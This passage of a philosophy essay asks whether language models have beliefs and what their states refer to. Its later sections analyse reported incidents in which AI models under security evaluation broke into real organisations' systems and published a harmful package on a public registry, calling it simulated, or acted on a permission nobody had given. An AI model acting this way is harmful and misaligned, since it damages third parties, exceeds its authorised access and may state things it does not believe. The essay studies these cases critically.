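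If the model has intentions of its own, there is no puzzle, because it could introduce a name as people do on Kripke's account, by intending to use it for a certain individual. Interpretationism, the view that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best explain its behaviour, makes it fairly easy to accept that a model has intentions. Lederman and Mahowald judge an explanation by whether its predictions are accurate, cover a wide range of circumstances and are easy to work out. If we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it may add that Lu holds office hours and reads French. We could in principle explain this by the model's weights, but it is far easier to suppose that the model believes Lu is a professor and has some general beliefs about professors. If the model then makes up that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will say Lu's office is in Cambridge.

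Lederman and Mahowald conclude only that novel reference is some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. Someone who rejects interpretationism can accept their account of ordinary output and deny that invented names refer to anything. They have some sympathy with this position, though it implies that a text that appears to be about Robespierre is not about him. The alternative is a new theory of how names can originate without anyone intending anything.

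The Robespierre example also has a problem with determinacy that they don't discuss. Louis de Saint-Just sat on the Committee of Public Safety too, and went to the guillotine on the same day. If "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre and not Saint-Just, something besides those few facts has to settle it. With a human author, we would ask whom she had in mind. With a model, we could go back to the point where it introduced the name and ask many times who Starlight is. If it nearly always answered "Robespierre", we could reasonably say it had chosen him. If a third of the answers were "Saint-Just", it probably hadn't chosen anybody, and the name would have no determinate reference however good the story was. The picture is a better example, because the thing the model names is there in the text.

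### Whether beliefs predict what models do

Interpretationists need evidence that belief attributions predict a model's behaviour. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested this on nine models, with 500 cases in each of three areas. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would have the higher average result. Smolin and Wilder asked 16 separate questions about each case. Three were about how likely something was, and thirteen called for a decision, such as whether to test the patient or vote against the player.

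Many of the decisions came in three equivalent forms. In one set, the model was told to act if the probability was above one third, told to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that wins two points if the event occurs and loses one if it doesn't. Suppose a model thinks the probability is 40 per cent, which is above one third. Its expected loss is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 if it doesn't act and 0.6 if it does, and the bet would gain it 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average. A model with a stable belief should therefore act in the first two forms and take the bet in the third.

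Smolin and Wilder then tried to represent everything that a model said about a case by a single number *z* between 0 and 1, its degree of belief. They assumed that:

log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of *z*, with β greater than 0

The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The model is as likely to act as not when the log-odds of *z* equal −α/β. If α is 0.69 and β is 1, for example, that value of *z* is about one third, as the instructions above specify. They estimated *z* from some of the model's answers and used it to predict the others, which would fail if the answers had nothing in common.

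The formula worked well for the most capable models. Its predictions put cases in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and accounted for roughly 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. They remained accurate for forms of question and areas that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting the formula. Asking one of the best models for a probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all its other answers combined. Weaker models were much less predictable, and often needed to be surer of something to bet on it than to act on it in other ways.

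Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all this and still deny that models have beliefs. Their test also covers only one-off decisions about yes-or-no questions. *z* measures how strongly a model believes something, not which individual the belief is about. The model receives a list of clinical and demographic facts about each patient, so two patients with the same record would get the same *z*. The belief is about one of them only if the record came from that patient.

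The experiment also bears on what has the belief. Smolin and Wilder had two of the models reason about a case five times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning came before. So two conversations with the same model may involve different beliefs. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) count the model as it runs in a single conversation among the strongest candidates for what has an AI system's mental states. Other strong candidates involve the persona the model adopts. For invented names, the model in a single conversation is the obvious choice, because a model that has called Robespierre "Marion Starlight" in one conversation will not know the name in the next.

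### Standards and weaker words

Many philosophers think that belief also depends on what goes on inside a system. Beckmann and Butlin mention work by Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein as part of the case that some of a model's representations do the job of beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, require both internal representations and stable dispositions to act. They take five conditions on representation from rival theories. A system's states should:

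1. carry information about the world;
2. help to cause what the system does;
3. support reasoning of a familiar kind;
4. have a structure that mirrors what they represent;
5. have come to carry their information through some process of selection.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet all five conditions, but find the evidence on action inconclusive. Models' behaviour in games suggests that they make plans, but it isn't clear that their output is stable enough to count as pursuing goals. Smolin and Wilder's results provide some of the missing evidence, since the best models decided consistently across very different questions. However, each decision was only an answer to a prompt.

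The five conditions are less useful for finding out which thing a belief is about, because a model could meet all of them and still have the same state for two different mathematicians.

If "belief" seems too strong a word for machines, we could use a weaker one. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act, think and feel in certain ways, whatever mechanism is responsible. Someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous, for example, will tend to say so, avoid wearing them and recoil at the sight of them. Because feelings count, a system with no conscious experience could be at most a borderline believer. Schwitzgebel expects people to disagree for a long time about whether AI systems are conscious, so he suggests writing "belief" with an asterisk for a state that has everything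 except the conscious part, though he expects people to forget the asterisk. A language model has the starred belief that Paris is the capital of France if, among other things, it consistently says so when asked and often relies on it when the subject comes up.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes "generalized propositional attitudes". Ordinary propositional attitudes include believing, wanting or intending that something is so. The generalized kind also covers a mouse's mental map, and even a thermostat that represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. Chalmers wants to keep representing something distinct from aiming at it, because an AI system that represents a group of people as often being refused loans may be well informed, but one whose goal is that they often be refused loans is dangerous.

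Both proposals let us discuss AI systems without first deciding whether they have minds, but they don't make it easier to say what a state is about. One of Schwitzgebel's examples is a nursing robot that thinks the pills are in the second drawer on the left. With or without the asterisk, something has to make this a belief about the drawer in this ward and not an identical drawer upstairs. Whether the robot is wrong about that drawer doesn't seem to depend on whether it feels anything, so the starred notion is enough for most of the cases here.

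### Models that took real systems for simulated ones

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described how Claude models had gained access to the computer systems of real organisations during security tests. The models were supposed to break into a practice target and find a hidden piece of information. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. Anthropic said that in most cases the models had a "false belief" about whether their surroundings were real.

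In September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic regretted making such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on the models' own statements. The assessment also added a fourth incident. Only two of the four models had described the outside systems as simulated. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An early version of Opus 4.6 also treated the systems it found as part of the exercise, without calling them simulated.

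The hardest case is Claude Mythos 5, which published a harmful software package on a public registry while repeatedly writing that the registry was simulated. It is unclear whether it had a false belief about the real registry or a belief about a simulated registry that didn't exist.

On a causal view, the model's belief was about the real one, because the replies it was reading came from there. Openshaw's Halle, who expects to hallucinate and then sees a real elephant, is in much the same position. If she thinks "that is a hallucination", she is thinking about the elephant, and she is wrong. On the causal view, we can also say when a belief about a particular organisation became possible. When the model published the package, it did not know that the security company whose scanner would automatically install it existed, and it could not have had a belief about that company in particular.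 It could have one once data from the scanner reached it, and it then took the scanners to be scripted parts of the exercise.

An interpretationist would look at what the model did. Its next step repeatedly depended on what the registry had returned, so an interpretation that left out the registry would predict very little of its behavior. A perfect replica of the registry would have led to the same steps, but the model was connected to the real one, and that connection determines which object its beliefs are about, as it did for the thermostat in Room 12.

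An interpretationist would find it harder to say what the model believed about the registry. When Anthropic replayed one stage of the run with clearer signs that the network was real, the model wrote that it might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent. But it went ahead in about 45 per cent of replays with or without the clearer signs. Only a flat statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. The model may have believed the registry was simulated and been slow to give up the idea, or it may have suspected the registry was real and carried on. Tools that translate activations into words gave some hints of unstated doubt, but Anthropic considers these inconclusive.

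Dickie's principle, on which beliefs are about whatever the thinker's way of justifying them converges on, also implies that the model's beliefs were about the real registry. The model learned about the registry by sending it requests and reading the replies. This is a good way to find out whether an account exists or an upload has succeeded, so the model would have been unlucky to be wrong about these things. It wasn't unlucky to be wrong about whether the registry was real, because it had good evidence and misread it. Separate copies of the model, shown each piece of evidence on its own, judged that 79 per cent of it came from real systems, but during the run the model's reasoning clearly identified only 1 per cent of it as coming from real systems. So its belief that the registry was simulated was unjustified, but it was still about the registry. Like the scholars' beliefs about Geraint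 the Blue Bard, any beliefs the model had about the designers of the simulated registry weren't about anyone, because nobody had designed such a thing.

All three approaches therefore agree that the model's states were about the real registry, which matters for whether we can call the model mistaken. If its states had been about a simulated registry, "this is harmless" would not have been false of anything. Because they were about the real one, the statement was false, and we can ask whether the model believed it. If it did, it made a mistake through biased reasoning. If it didn't, it said something it did not believe, which is worse than a mistake.

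It is easier to say what mistake Opus 4.7 made. In replays, adding evidence that the company was real barely changed how often the model acted against it (69 per cent before, 67 after). A notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted reduced this to 23 per cent, and a firm instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. This is roughly what we would expect if the model believed that the company was real and that it had permission. The second belief was shallow, though. The model initially said that it had permission in 75 per cent of answers, but when Anthropic asked who had given that permission, it always conceded that nobody had.

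### Four systems and five requirements

The models in these incidents could send a request to one particular system and read its reply, so it is fairly clear what their states were about. Other machines have less contact of this kind with particular objects. In the table, "partly" marks the doubtful cases.

| System | Causal link to the object | Narrowing by rich connections | Re-identification | Inference | Investigation |
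|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Text-only language model | partly | partly | partly | yes | partly |
| Agent with tools and memory | yes | yes | partly | yes | partly |
| Robot that tracks objects | yes | partly | partly | partly | partly |

The causal link and re-identification matter most in determining which thing a state is about, while inference matters most in determining whether the state is a belief. The robot is therefore better placed than the language model to have states about one particular mug, but less well placed to have beliefs.

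A text-only model's causal link to a mathematician depends on the history of her name, which may trace back to two people or, if the model has made her up, to nobody. That history must also be the main thing that rules out odd interpretations, since more sentences alone can't. The model can re-identify her by name and circumstances, but it may merge her with a namesake. It can also notice a contradiction and withdraw a claim, but this is a limited kind of investigation, since it can't get new evidence about her.

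Agents can do much more to find an individual again, depending on what they store. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) describes agents in a simulated town called Smallville, each of which keeps a written record of what it observes and uses it to make plans. One agent, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, met every resident to invite them and ask for suggestions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that a sentence in such a record plays the role of a belief. In a small town, a name is enough to make the sentence about one resident. An agent that works on the open internet needs a more specific identifier, such as the address of the mathematician's own page, or its note may later lead it to someone else with the same name.

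There is a different reason to doubt that agents investigate. An internal research model in Anthropic's incidents did test whether the internet it had reached was real, and wrote about 50,000 tokens of reasoning on the question. The model counted 31 per cent of what it found as evidence of a real network, while a separate copy counted 66 per cent. The model concluded that the network was a replica. It later recognised the name of a real company and stopped, but when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, it stopped within ten steps only 5.5 per cent of the time. The model could look for evidence and correct itself, but it did not do so reliably when the evidence conflicted with completing its task.

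The kitchen robot's camera and arm connect its state to a mug rather than to an image on its sensor, but they don't settle whether the state is about the mug or only its current temporal stage. The robot can follow a mug that stays in view, infer which mug it is probably seeing, and check the number on a mug's base to save time. But it may confuse two identical mugs once somebody has moved them, it can't conclude from a chip that a mug might cut somebody's lip, and it would never wonder whether somebody had switched the numbers.
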